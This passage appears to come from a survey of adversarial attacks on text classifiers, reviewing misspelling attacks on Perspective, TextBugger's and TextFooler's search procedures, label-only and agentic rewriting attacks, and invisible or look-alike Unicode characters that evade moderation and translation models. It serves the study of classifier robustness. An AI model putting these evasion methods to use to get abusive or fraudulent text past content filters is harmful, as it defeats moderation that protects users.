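The edits lowered the toxicity scores of all nine phrases from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. Negating the insults worked much less well. "You're not an idiot" still scored 73%, more than three times the score of "you're an idiiot", so the score seems to have depended mainly on whether the classifier recognised an insulting word.

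Hosseini and colleagues also noticed that most misspelled or random words received the same score, 34%, as one would expect from a model that replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same token. But they describe the system as "somewhat robust" to random misspellings of toxic words, which is odd if it treats all misspellings alike. Perhaps its vocabulary included some of the more common misspellings.

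The nine phrases prove only that the attack was possible. They were short, and most depended on one or two insults. The paper doesn't report how many alterations failed before one worked, so it gives no success rate or query count. It also includes no ordinary comments and no test with readers, although almost anyone could read "id.iots".

More worryingly for moderators, an alteration that worked in one phrase usually worked in others. An attacker could therefore compile a dictionary of working misspellings once and reuse it without further queries, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer could reuse a list of good words. This also weakens a defence that Hosseini and colleagues suggested, temporarily blocking users after several rejected comments, because an attacker with separate access to Perspective could do all the testing there and submit only the final version to the newspaper's website.

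### How TextBugger picks its edits

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) replaced the manual trial and error with an algorithm. The algorithm needs access to the classifier's scores, and it saves queries by looking for important sentences before it looks for important words.

The attacker splits the text into sentences and submits each one alone. Sentences that receive a different label from the whole text drop out, such as a line of praise in a hostile review. The attacker sorts the rest by their score for the original label and starts with the highest. Within that sentence, the attacker ranks the words by deletion, as in DeepWordBug's simplest variant, and then works down the ranking. For each word, the algorithm generates up to five candidate edits, here applied to "foolish":

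| Edit | Example | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish | words under six letters |
| Delete a letter | folish | not the first or last |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | fooilsh | not the first or last; words over four letters |
| Substitute a look-alike character or a neighbouring key | fo0lish | |
| Substitute a related word | silly | one of the five nearest in a table of word vectors |

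(The first example, which comes from the paper, breaks the paper's own rule about word length.)

The attacker submits the text with each candidate in turn and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If the label has changed, the attack stops. If the similarity score between the altered and original texts has dropped to 0.8 or below, it fails. Otherwise it moves on to the next word, and then to the next sentence.

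Suppose a review has 12 sentences of 18 words each, and three edits in one sentence change its label. The attacker needs one query for the original text, 12 for the sentences, 18 for the words and 15 for the candidate edits, or 46 in total. Ranking all 216 words by deletion would take 217 queries before the first edit. Each additional sentence takes another query, so the total grows linearly with the length of the text, though far more slowly than a query per word. Li and colleagues describe this growth as sub-linear, which is not strictly correct.

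### Results on fifteen targets

Li and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers and five toxicity classifiers. They call all fifteen real-world online systems, which slightly overstates it, since only twelve were ready-made commercial services. Two of the others were copies of fastText, Facebook's free classification software, and Li and colleagues had trained one of these themselves. The third was IBM's toxicity classifier, which used a model they had also trained.

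The table shows results for eight of the twelve services. Li and colleagues tested the sentiment services on IMDB film reviews and the toxicity services on Wikipedia comments averaging 55 words. For comparison, they also ran DeepWordBug, altering 10% of the words.

| Service | Success, DeepWordBug | Success, TextBugger | Words changed by TextBugger | Seconds per text, DeepWordBug | Seconds per text, TextBugger |
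|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (sentiment) | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% | 44 | 5 |
| Microsoft Azure (sentiment) | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% | 182 | 23 |
| IBM Watson (sentiment) | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 691 | 99 |
| TheySay (sentiment) | 9.5% | 94.3% | 4.1% | 889 | 134 |
| Google Cloud (sentiment) | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 267 | 33 |
| ParallelDots (toxicity) | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% | 149 | 23 |
| Aylien (toxicity) | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% | 229 | 37 |
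| Perspective (toxicity) | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 400 | 103 |

Altering two or three words in an average review was enough to change the rating from Amazon's service. In one example, the service rated a review of a Jodie Foster film 100% negative. It rated the same review 89% positive when "weak" contained a space and "unfortunately" and "terrible" each contained a look-alike character. Results on single-sentence reviews were similar, with success rates between 87% and 99% on the nine commercial sentiment services.

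Perspective was the hardest of the commercial services to fool, but altering three words in a typical comment still fooled it in 60% of cases. Its accuracy before the attack was also unusually high, at 98.7%. The comments came from a public competition for which Jigsaw itself had supplied data, so Perspective may well have been trained on some of them.

TextBugger's lead over DeepWordBug suggests that the services did not all turn every misspelling into the same unknown token, since an attacker would then have gained little by comparing several misspellings of a word. TextBugger's best edit was usually an inserted space against Amazon and Microsoft, and a look-alike character against IBM Watson and all the toxicity classifiers. Replacing a word with a related one was seldom the best choice, so character edits account for most of the attack's success. The comparison somewhat favors TextBugger,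 because it tested each of its misspellings, while this version of DeepWordBug picked them at random.

Li and colleagues don't say how many texts they sent to each service. It can't have been all 25,000 reviews in the test set, since DeepWordBug would have needed 200 days to process them one at a time on IBM Watson. The 100% figures may therefore rest on a fairly small sample. The share of words changed presumably covers only successful attacks, because a failed attack would usually have kept changing words.

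They also report time instead of queries, and time depends on the network and on each company's servers, so the ratio between two attacks on the same service is more useful. On the long reviews, TextBugger was between 5 and 15 times as fast as DeepWordBug, roughly as the query counts in the example above would suggest. The monetary cost is trivial. Perspective was free, and *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) gives the price of Microsoft's moderation service as $0.40 per 1,000 calls, so 46 queries cost about two cents.

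Whether an attack on a toxicity scorer succeeds also depends on the threshold for calling a comment toxic. Perspective returns only a toxicity score, and Li and colleagues treated a score of 22% as a 78% verdict of "non-toxic". Each website chooses its own threshold and may send doubtful comments to a person for review. An attack that lowers a score from 92% to 22% would get past most of these setups, but one that lowers it only to 45% would fail wherever the threshold is 40%.

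Li and colleagues also tested how often adversarial examples made with white-box access to three small models of their own fooled the commercial services. Between 23% and 54% of the toxic comments fooled the toxicity classifiers. The best set fooled Perspective 38% of the time, slightly more often than DeepWordBug did with direct access. Fewer examples, 15% to 40%, fooled the sentiment classifiers.

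### Whether readers noticed

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Li and colleagues tested their altered texts on people. They recruited 297 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them original and adversarial film reviews and Wikipedia comments. All the adversarial texts had fooled a classifier, half of them in white-box attacks. The workers labelled each text as positive or negative, or as toxic or non-toxic, and marked anything that looked wrong.

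They gave the correct label to 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the adversarial ones. With about 3,200 answers in all, the 0.6-point gap could easily be due to chance. Most of the errors in both groups came from a few ambiguous texts.

The workers spotted 30% of the attack's edits and 38% of the mistakes already in the texts, so the edits were slightly harder to notice than ordinary mistakes. Inserted spaces stood out most, followed by look-alike characters, though hardly anyone noticed a 1 in place of an l.

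This is good evidence that a text with a few such edits keeps its label, but weaker evidence for the hardest cases, such as the Aylien toxicity classifier, where the attack had to change about a third of the words.

### What the companies did

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in the next version. The paper doesn't name the companies that replied, and the researchers didn't test the next versions.

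TextBugger tests one obvious fix, which is to run the altered texts through Microsoft's spelling checker before classification. This cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 21% on Amazon's sentiment service and from 60% to 36% on Perspective. As in Gao and colleagues' test of an autocorrector, the attacker did not know about the checker and so did not try to evade it.

Perspective is the only one of these services with a useful public record of how it later scored these attacks. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, resubmitted some of the old adversarial examples in 2022. The score for the "idiiot" phrase had risen from 0.20 in 2017 to 0.88, and the score for the "mo.ron" phrase from 0.13 to 0.86. Two examples from other researchers' attacks had risen from 0.07 to 0.55 and from 0.27 to 0.74.

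Ye and colleagues conclude that Google had developed defences against machine-generated attacks. Four phrases are weak evidence for this, especially since two came from the best-known paper on the subject and could have ended up in the training data. A fairer test would use misspellings that nobody had tried on Perspective before.

*NoisyHate* ran such a test with toxic comments from a public dataset. It used its own BERT model to find the most important word in each comment and replaced that word with a spelling people had actually used on social media, such as "stuppppid" or "5tupid". Crowd workers then removed the unconvincing results, which left 1,339 sentences. With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the clean versions and 67.2% of the misspelled ones. The next best model caught 55.7% of the misspelled ones. The words were chosen without querying Perspective, so a search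 like TextBugger's would presumably have made it miss more.

### A model that reads bytes

Google also built a replacement model with no vocabulary at all. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a classifier that takes in a text as a sequence of bytes and learns for itself how to group them. At each position i it considers blocks of one to four bytes. A small scoring network gives each block size b a weight P, and the weights at each position add up to 1. The model then mixes the vectors X of the blocks in those proportions:

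X̂ᵢ = Σ_b P_b,ᵢ · X_b,ᵢ

It averages the results over neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence, and passes them to an ordinary language-model architecture. A typo changes only the blocks around it, but it may make a subword tokenizer split the whole word differently.

To test this, Lees and colleagues garbled a set of English comments. They listed readable substitutes for every letter (such as "4", "@" or "/\" for "a") and also allowed vowels to become asterisks or disappear. They then replaced each letter with a fixed probability, from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points. They measured AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one; guessing gives 50%.

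On clean text, the byte-level model, the existing Perspective model and two subword models performed about equally well. All four got worse as the garbling increased, but the byte-level model performed best at every level. After further training on comments with 30% of their letters garbled, the byte-level model regained its clean-text performance, with an AUC of 86.0%. One of the subword models, given the same training, reached 84.5%, about two points below its own clean-text performance.

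These results favour reading bytes, but they do not test the model against an attacker, because the garbling was random and nobody searched for the worst edit to each comment. Lees and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not represent realistic attacks. They also tested a smaller version of the model than the one Google put into service.

The new model can't easily explain the improvement in English that Ye and colleagues found, either. Google launched it in December 2021 for ten newly added languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. English stayed on the old model unless users requested an experimental score, and Google planned to move the other languages over later. The higher scores in 2022 more likely came from ordinary retraining of the old model, but outsiders can't check. Hartmann and colleagues' review of 241 papers on Perspective found that Jigsaw retrained it without version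 numbers or a public log of changes. One such update halved the number of texts labelled toxic in an unchanged standard collection. Part of any difference between 2017 and 2022 may therefore have nothing to do with misspellings.

### Evidence from other moderation services

Other moderation services had the same weakness as Perspective. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, tested it alongside services from the Chinese companies Baidu and Huawei. They first read 2,000 real messages in English and Chinese, of which 1,476 were toxic and 121 had been deliberately disguised. The most common disguise, used in 36% of cases, was a word that sounds the same, like "nite" for "night". Swapped letters, which are common in research attacks, accounted for only 4%.

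Wang and colleagues then applied eleven such disguises to known toxic texts, without using queries to choose among them. The highest rates at which the altered texts got past the services were 83.9% for Google, 82.5% for Huawei and 51% for Baidu. These figures don't measure misspelling alone, because the disguises include translating words and surrounding the text with harmless sentences.

More recent audits have mostly not tested character edits. Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit sent five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, but it swapped the names of social groups and did not change spelling. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested AutoMod, the filter on the streaming site Twitch, with character edits that included dots and spaces inside words. It used only 50 hand-picked fragments, too few to estimate a failure rate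 precisely. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) cites earlier studies to argue that typos can evade deployed text filters, but its own experiments are on images.

The 2025 audit shows that evading a filter may not require a misspelling. Perspective missed 21% of the toxic comments in a collection of explicit abuse, and 75% in a partly machine-written collection of hateful statements that mostly avoid slurs. According to the 2026 review, Perspective also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would have missed an insult further down even if it was spelled correctly.

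Perspective is still running in December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day and offers customers no help in moving to another service. It cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can go on studying it. But a query attack needs scores for new texts, so after the shutdown nobody will be able to repeat the 2017 experiment or TextBugger's on the service itself.

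## Word substitution, and whether the altered text keeps its meaning

TextBugger occasionally replaced a word with a related one instead of misspelling it. Other attacks rely entirely on such replacements. A spelling corrector won't change "horrific" back to "terrible" in a review, and readers have less reason to be suspicious than if the word were misspelled. But few words have exact synonyms, so a substituted word may change the text's meaning, whereas a misspelled word keeps its meaning as long as people recognise it.

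### From a genetic search to TextFooler

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm to find synonyms that would fool a classifier. They drew candidates from word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The attacker picks a word at random, takes its eight nearest neighbours, keeps the four that best fit the context according to a language model, and queries the classifier to find the one that shifts the score most. Sixty texts altered in this way form the first generation. To make each new text, the attacker takes every word at random from one of two parent texts, then makes one more substitution. This continues for up to 20 generations. The search fooled a sentiment LSTM on 97% of film reviews by changing 14.7% of the words, and an entailment model on 70% of sentence pairs by changing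 23%.

TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs far fewer queries because it edits one word at a time and never goes back. It works as follows:

1. Rank the words by deletion, as TextBugger does, leaving out very common ones such as "the".
2. Take the most important word and find up to 50 neighbours in the adjusted word vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
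3. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard it if the similarity score for the whole text is too low.
5. Query the classifier with the texts that are left. If any of them gets a wrong label, choose the one with the highest similarity score and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and move on to the next word.

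If Y is the correct label and X∖w is the text without word w, the importance of w is

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

The second bracket applies only when deleting the word changes the label from Y to another label Z. It gives extra weight to words whose removal is enough to cause an error.

The similarity check may be weaker than described. The paper's text describes comparing each new version with the original, but its pseudocode compares each one with the previous version. If the program follows the pseudocode, ten substitutions could each pass the check and still leave the text very different from the original.

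BERT was new in 2019, and TextFooler showed that it was easy to fool. These are the results on 1,000 texts from each dataset:

| Task | BERT's accuracy before | After | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (MR) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| News topics (AG's News) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
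| Entailment (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

Against an LSTM on IMDB, TextFooler had a success rate of 99.7%, compared with 86.7% for TextBugger. TextFooler's word ranking mattered a great deal. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in MR but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%. TextFooler became a standard baseline for later attacks, including the punctuation attacks of 2023.

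A third approach trains a model to write the adversarial examples. Vijayaraghavan and Roy first taught a generator to paraphrase and misspell, using 5 million pairs of texts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. The reward combined one minus the target classifier's probability for the correct label, a measure of similar meaning with half that weight, and a measure of similar spelling with a quarter. For each text, the generator wrote two versions, one sampled at random and one made of its most probable choices, and learned from the difference between their rewards. It cut a word-level CNN's accuracy on IMDB from 89.95% to 18.5%, while DeepWordBug cut it to 28.13%. The generator needed many queries during training, but it could then rewrite a new text without a separate search.

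### Did readers still find the same meaning?

All three teams asked people to label the altered texts, and the labels usually matched those of the originals. Alzantot and colleagues' 20 volunteers gave the original label 92.3% of the time, and Vijayaraghavan and Roy's raters did so 94.6% of the time. For TextFooler, the labels of original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% on entailment.

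The figure is lower for entailment because changing a single word can change whether the conclusion follows from the premise. Jin and colleagues give the example of the premise "a kid with red hat is running" and the conclusion "a kid is running", which follows from it. If the attacker changes "kid" to "girl" in the conclusion, it no longer follows. A classifier that changes its answer is then correct, so the altered text is not an adversarial example.

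Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that the earlier studies had also been wrong to ask judges whether sentences were "similar", since people may say yes merely because the sentences share most of their words. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 ("agree") as the minimum acceptable score. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's 2.70. In one example, the attack changed a director's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Half of TextFooler's texts also had more grammatical errors than the originals, according to a grammar checker.

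*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports the largest test with readers. In it, 378 people read original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. The altered reviews came from nine word-substitution attacks that had all fooled a sentiment classifier. Participants labelled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts correctly. The paper emphasizes that people put 28% of the altered texts in a different class, but they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 of those 28 points.

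The average hides large differences between attacks:

| Attack | Correct label from readers | Thought to be computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA (genetic search) | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

BAE and CLARE did little better than guessing would on a two-label task. Both use a language model to propose words that fit the surrounding text, but a word can fit and still mean the opposite of the one it replaces. For example, "awful" fits after "the food was" as naturally as "delicious" does. TextFooler's synonym table and similarity check seem to have prevented most such reversals.

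Readers of TextFooler's altered text usually recovered the right sentiment, but they rated its preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. This is consistent with both Jin and colleagues' 92% and Morris and colleagues' low score, because a review can say something rather different and still be favourable. Whether the change in meaning matters depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone trying to get an abusive comment past a filter may not care about the exact wording, but someone spreading a particular false claim does. A researcher measuring a classifier's errors needs the correct label to stay the same, and in entailment a small change of meaning often changes the label.

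Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) write in *TextGrad* that query-based attacks tend to produce ambiguous or invalid texts, most of which change the original meaning. Their alternative uses gradients, so it needs white-box access. It produced more fluent text than TextFooler, as measured by a language model, but fluency doesn't guarantee that the text keeps its original meaning.

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that character edits easily preserve meaning, whereas word substitutions often do not. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character edits out of their study on the grounds that people notice them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. But readers judged about 60% of the word-substituted texts to be computer-altered, so attacks without misspellings can be noticeable too.

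### Stricter limits, fewer successes

One reply to the critics is that an attacker can reject bad synonyms. Morris and colleagues tested this by using human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute to 0.9, raised the minimum between the original and altered texts to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The average meaning rating rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 4.18 on MR and 3.94 on Yelp, which was just short of the minimum they had set. Judges identified the altered MR texts with 58.8% accuracy, down from 69.2%; guessing would give 50%.

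The price was most of the attack's success against BERT:

| Dataset | Success with original limits | Success with stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on individual words caused most of the drop in success rates. Without it, success rates rose again to between 53% and 87%, even with the other two limits in place. Removing the grammar checker made almost no difference.

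A similarity limit of 0.9 also rejects good synonyms, leaving the attacker very little to try, so we can't conclude that only about a tenth of TextFooler's original successes were genuine. On MR, the strict version used an average of 27 queries per text. Ranking the words of a 20-word sentence can take 21 of those, which leaves about six queries for testing substitutions. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to *current* synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar, but leave open how well models would withstand better paraphrases.

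Their experiment also compared the genetic search with TextFooler under the same limits. The genetic search succeeded slightly more often, on 12.0% of MR texts against TextFooler's 10.6%, and needed about 4,400 queries per text. TextFooler had seemed better in an earlier comparison, but it had used looser limits there.

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" success rate, which counts an example only if human annotators agree that it keeps its original meaning. This avoids relying on an automatic threshold but requires paying annotators, and most later papers have continued to use automatic scores.

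### Walking back from a wrong label

TextFooler and the genetic search both need the classifier's scores. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes an attack that needs only its labels, because it starts with a misclassified text and works back toward the original, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer worked back from a legitimate message.

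The attacker first replaces words at random positions with random synonyms, up to 30% of the text, until the label changes. This usually alters the text far more than necessary. The attacker then restores each original word on its own and checks whether the label stays wrong. The attacker sorts the restorations that pass this test by how similar they make the text to the original, and applies them in that order until the next one would bring back the correct label.

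Suppose an attacker has changed "a wonderful film with a superb cast" to "a marvellous film with a splendid cast", which the classifier labels negative. Changing "splendid" back to "superb" leaves the label negative, so the attacker restores "superb". Changing "marvellous" back to "wonderful" as well would make the label positive again, so the attacker keeps "marvellous" as the only substitution.

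A genetic search then tries to restore more of the original words or replace synonyms with closer ones. It keeps only versions that the classifier still mislabels, and favours those most similar to the original text. The attacker can compute similarity without querying the classifier, so the search can measure small improvements even though each query returns only a label.

On IMDB, with BERT as the target, the random stage altered 20.1% of the words. Restoring words reduced this to 6.0%, and adding the genetic search reduced it to 3.1%. The final attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 1.1%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, which altered twice as many words. It also did better than TextFooler against BERT on the other four classification datasets, but not on SNLI.

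The attacker who sees less probably does better because it searches for much longer. For a text with ten substituted words, building the genetic algorithm's first population can take about 510 queries, because the attacker may have to test each original word and up to 50 synonyms for it. Up to 100 further rounds follow. Maheshwary and colleagues compared accuracy, grammar and the share of words changed, but not the number of queries, which a real service would limit or charge for.

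### Smaller budgets, and attacks in sequence

Later label-only attacks were designed to use fewer queries. According to *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026), TextHacker records which edits changed the label and uses that record to estimate which words matter. VIWHard finds important words with a model on the attacker's own computer, and HQAAttack focuses on improving the substitutions in a text that the classifier already mislabels.

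OASIS combines such attacks. Each succeeds on somewhat different texts, so a weaker attack may work where a stronger one fails. Chen and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search the possible ordered sequences of three attacks from a pool of seven for one that succeeded often while changing few words. They ran this search once, on 100 film-review sentences with BERT as the target, and chose HQAAttack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. They used the same sequence against all other classifiers. Each attack starts from the original text, and the three share 1,000 queries. A result counts only if it changes at most 10% of the words and has a similarity score of at least 0.9.

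The table gives success rates for OASIS, with those of the best of the seven single attacks in brackets. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, a large language model, both as released and after further training on each task.

| Classifier | SST-2 | AG's News | Yahoo Answers | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level CNN | 52.3% (36.5%) | 60.3% (59.1%) | 79.8% (76.1%) | 85.2% (81.4%) |
| DistilBERT | 44.8% (43.8%) | 36.8% (32.5%) | 61.2% (55.6%) | 75.1% (73.9%) |
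| Qwen2.5, as released | 48.7% (47.2%) | 60.4% (53.6%) | 51.5% (49.4%) | 40.1% (38.3%) |
| Qwen2.5, further trained | 42.0% (37.5%) | 41.2% (40.4%) | 56.5% (55.8%) | 64.2% (61.3%) |

OASIS does better every time, though often by only a point or two. The order of the attacks can make a much larger difference. On Yahoo Answers, a sequence that ran VIWHard before HQAAttack fooled the further-trained Qwen2.5 on only 27.3% of texts, while HQAAttack alone fooled it on 55.8%. VIWHard had presumably used up most of the shared budget on these long texts before HQAAttack started.

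The genetic algorithm was probably unnecessary. Seven attacks allow only 210 ordered sequences of three, and testing them all could take fewer evaluations than running ten generations of 30 candidates.

Chen and colleagues also judged quality by automatic scores. Their similarity limit of 0.9 is well below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues found necessary, though the two groups may have used different sentence encoders. One accepted example begins "coldly are now two signs that m. night shyamalan 's debut feature". Readers would therefore probably reject some of the successes in the table.

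A thousand queries is still a lot for one text. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, allowed only ten queries per claim. Their attacker uses a language model to rewrite the whole claim, sends the result to an automated fact-checker, and has a second model revise the rewriting instructions if the verdict is still correct. This fooled three modern fact-checking systems on 20% to 40% of the claims they had originally judged correctly. DeepWordBug, TextBugger, TextFooler and CLARE fooled them on at most 3.9%, but these attacks had to work from a substitute model because they need scores.

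Whether a text keeps its meaning is even harder to judge when whole sentences are rewritten. Bethany and colleagues used two similarity scores and a GPT-4o check to confirm that each rewrite made the same claim, yet the successful rewrites tended to add words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Adding "reportedly" can make a false statement true, so a fact-checker that changes its verdict may not have made a mistake.

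## Invisible and look-alike characters

Readers can see misspellings, and word substitutions can change a text's meaning. An attacker can avoid both problems by changing only the text's underlying character codes. The text looks the same on screen, but the classifier receives different input.

### How two identical-looking texts can differ

Unicode, the standard that almost all software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point, and a font supplies the character's shape. Some characters with different code points look the same, such as the Latin letter a (U+0061) and its Cyrillic look-alike (U+0430). Others have no shape, such as the zero-width space (U+200B), which takes up no room on the line.

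Criminals used such tricks long before researchers tested them on language models. In July 2000, scammers collected passwords through a copy of PayPal's website whose address had a capital I in place of the final l in "PayPal". According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), phishing emails got past Microsoft's Office 365 in 2018 because the senders put zero-width characters inside malicious links.

In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues turned the idea into a general attack with four kinds of edit. The table shows each applied to the word "fool".

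| Edit | What the computer stores | What the reader sees | What is left without the hidden codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | fo, zero-width space, ol | fool | fool |
| Look-alike letter | fool with a Cyrillic o | fool | fool with a Cyrillic o |
| Reordering | ofol, plus ten direction codes | fool | ofol |
| Deletion | fov, backspace, ol | fool | fovol |

Direction codes exist because Hebrew and Arabic run right to left and often appear in the same document as English. They can make software display characters in a different order from the one in which they are stored. In one of the paper's examples, the reader sees "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321, so the account number in the French translation is 4321.

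The deletion edit works only if the program displaying the text carries out the backspace. It is also hard to pass on, because copying text from the screen usually loses the deleted letter, so the attacker has to submit the codes directly. The first two edits, invisible and look-alike characters, are easier to pass on. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) confirmed that they survive delivery by SMS and its successor RCS, and look the same on Android phones and iPhones.

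### What one invisible character does to a tokenizer

A subword tokenizer can merge only adjacent pieces, so a zero-width space in the middle of "father" keeps "fat" and "her" apart, much as a visible punctuation mark would. Of the 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, 11, including those of GPT-4o and Llama-3.2, keep zero-width characters as tokens. ByT5 reads each one as three extra bytes. Only the mBERT and XGLM tokenizers remove such characters or convert them to standard ones.

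Boucher and colleagues show the effect on an English-to-French translation model published by Facebook, using the sentence "And I think about my father." A vertical bar marks each invisible character. The BLEU score measures how closely a translation matches a human reference, up to 100.

| Invisible characters | Stored text | BLEU | Meaning of the French output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | And I think about my father. | 100 | And I think about my father. |
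| 1 | And I think a\|bout my father. | 19.3 | And I think it's the end of the road for my father. |
| 2 | And I think\| about my fat\|her. | 12.4 | A sentence about worrying over "my body fat" |
| 3 | An\|d I thi\|nk about my f\|ather. | 1.9 | A warning not to confuse one person's soul with another's |
| 5 | And\| I thi\|nk\| \|about my fathe\|r. | 0.9 | "And" dozens of times |

The first two errors arose because the model evidently treated the fragments "bout" and "fat" as separate words. With three or more invisible characters, the output has almost nothing to do with the input. This example is a single sentence, but average translation quality also fell as the number of edits rose.

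### Searching for the best positions

DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words first and then edit them. Boucher and colleagues choose the edits and their positions together, using a method called differential evolution. The attacker starts with 32 random candidates, each a list of numbers that specify which edits to make and where. To improve a candidate p, the attacker picks three others, a, b and c, and replaces some of p's numbers with

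p̂ₖ = aₖ + F · (bₖ − cₖ)

where F is a constant. (The paper's pseudocode subtracts b from itself, which must be a slip, because the last term would always be zero.) The attacker queries the model with the new version and keeps it if it does at least as much damage as p. After at most ten rounds of this, the attacker uses the best candidate. The algorithm as published needs about 350 queries per text, however long the text is.

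The search seems to find important words without ranking them. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same attack on a BERT-based fact-checking model and reported that the edits often fell on names and main verbs.

### How much damage five edits did

Boucher and colleagues tested five open models and three commercial services, making up to five edits per text. In most of the classification tests, the attacker had to make the classifier output a particular label, and the experimenters tried each possible label as the target.

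| Task | Model | Texts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | IBM's classifier | 250 | performance down by up to 75% |
| Entailment, chosen label | RoBERTa | 100 | 80.0% success |
| Emotion, chosen label | DistilBERT | 500 | 79.2% success |
| Finding names in text, chosen label | BERT | 500 | 90.2% success |

Two of these success rates need adjusting because they include cases where the target is already the correct label. Entailment has three labels, so an attacker who changes nothing succeeds about a third of the time. Without those cases, the success rate is about 70% for entailment and about 75% for the six emotions. The 90.2% for names uses a lenient rule, which counts an attack as successful if any one token in the sentence received the chosen label.

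A single hidden edit substantially lowered entailment accuracy, and three broke most of the models. On entailment, it took ten hidden edits to match the success of visible attacks such as TextBugger and DeepWordBug, so hidden edits are not unusually powerful individually. Their advantage is that the attacker can keep adding more without the reader noticing.

With label-only access, the entailment attack succeeded 79.6% of the time, almost as often as with scores, even though the search without scores is little better than guessing. This suggests that most well-spread sets of five hidden edits do serious damage, and that an attacker may hardly need a clever search.

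The commercial tests were small, covering 50 comments on Perspective and 20 sentences each on Google's and Microsoft's translation services, and they used a shortened search to save money. All three services were vulnerable, and examples made against one translation service also worked on the other. TextAttack now includes the attack as a ready-made recipe.

Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier, the BERT model or the DistilBERT model. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included such characters or, more probably, that the tokenizers discard them. The second explanation fits what Altıntaş and colleagues found for mBERT, which has a closely related tokenizer.

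It also helps explain why the other hidden edits still worked on these models. As the last column of the first table shows, a tokenizer that discards the codes still receives the swapped or extra letters. In one of the paper's examples, five deletion edits lowered the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%. Without the backspaces, the text reads "You akre aq Acoward and a fovJol", so a model that discards them receives ordinary misspellings that a reader cannot see.

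### Look-alikes that readers can see

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, had earlier tried edits that readers can see but easily read past. Their program, VIPER, swaps each character for a similar-looking one with probability p. It doesn't query the classifier or search for the important words.

Eger and colleagues used three sets of replacements. The "easy" set has one hand-picked accented version of each letter, such as ĉ for c. The second set uses Unicode's official character names, so any character described as a kind of small a can replace an a. The third set matches characters that look similar as 24-by-24-pixel images, so it sometimes replaces one letter with another, such as h with b.

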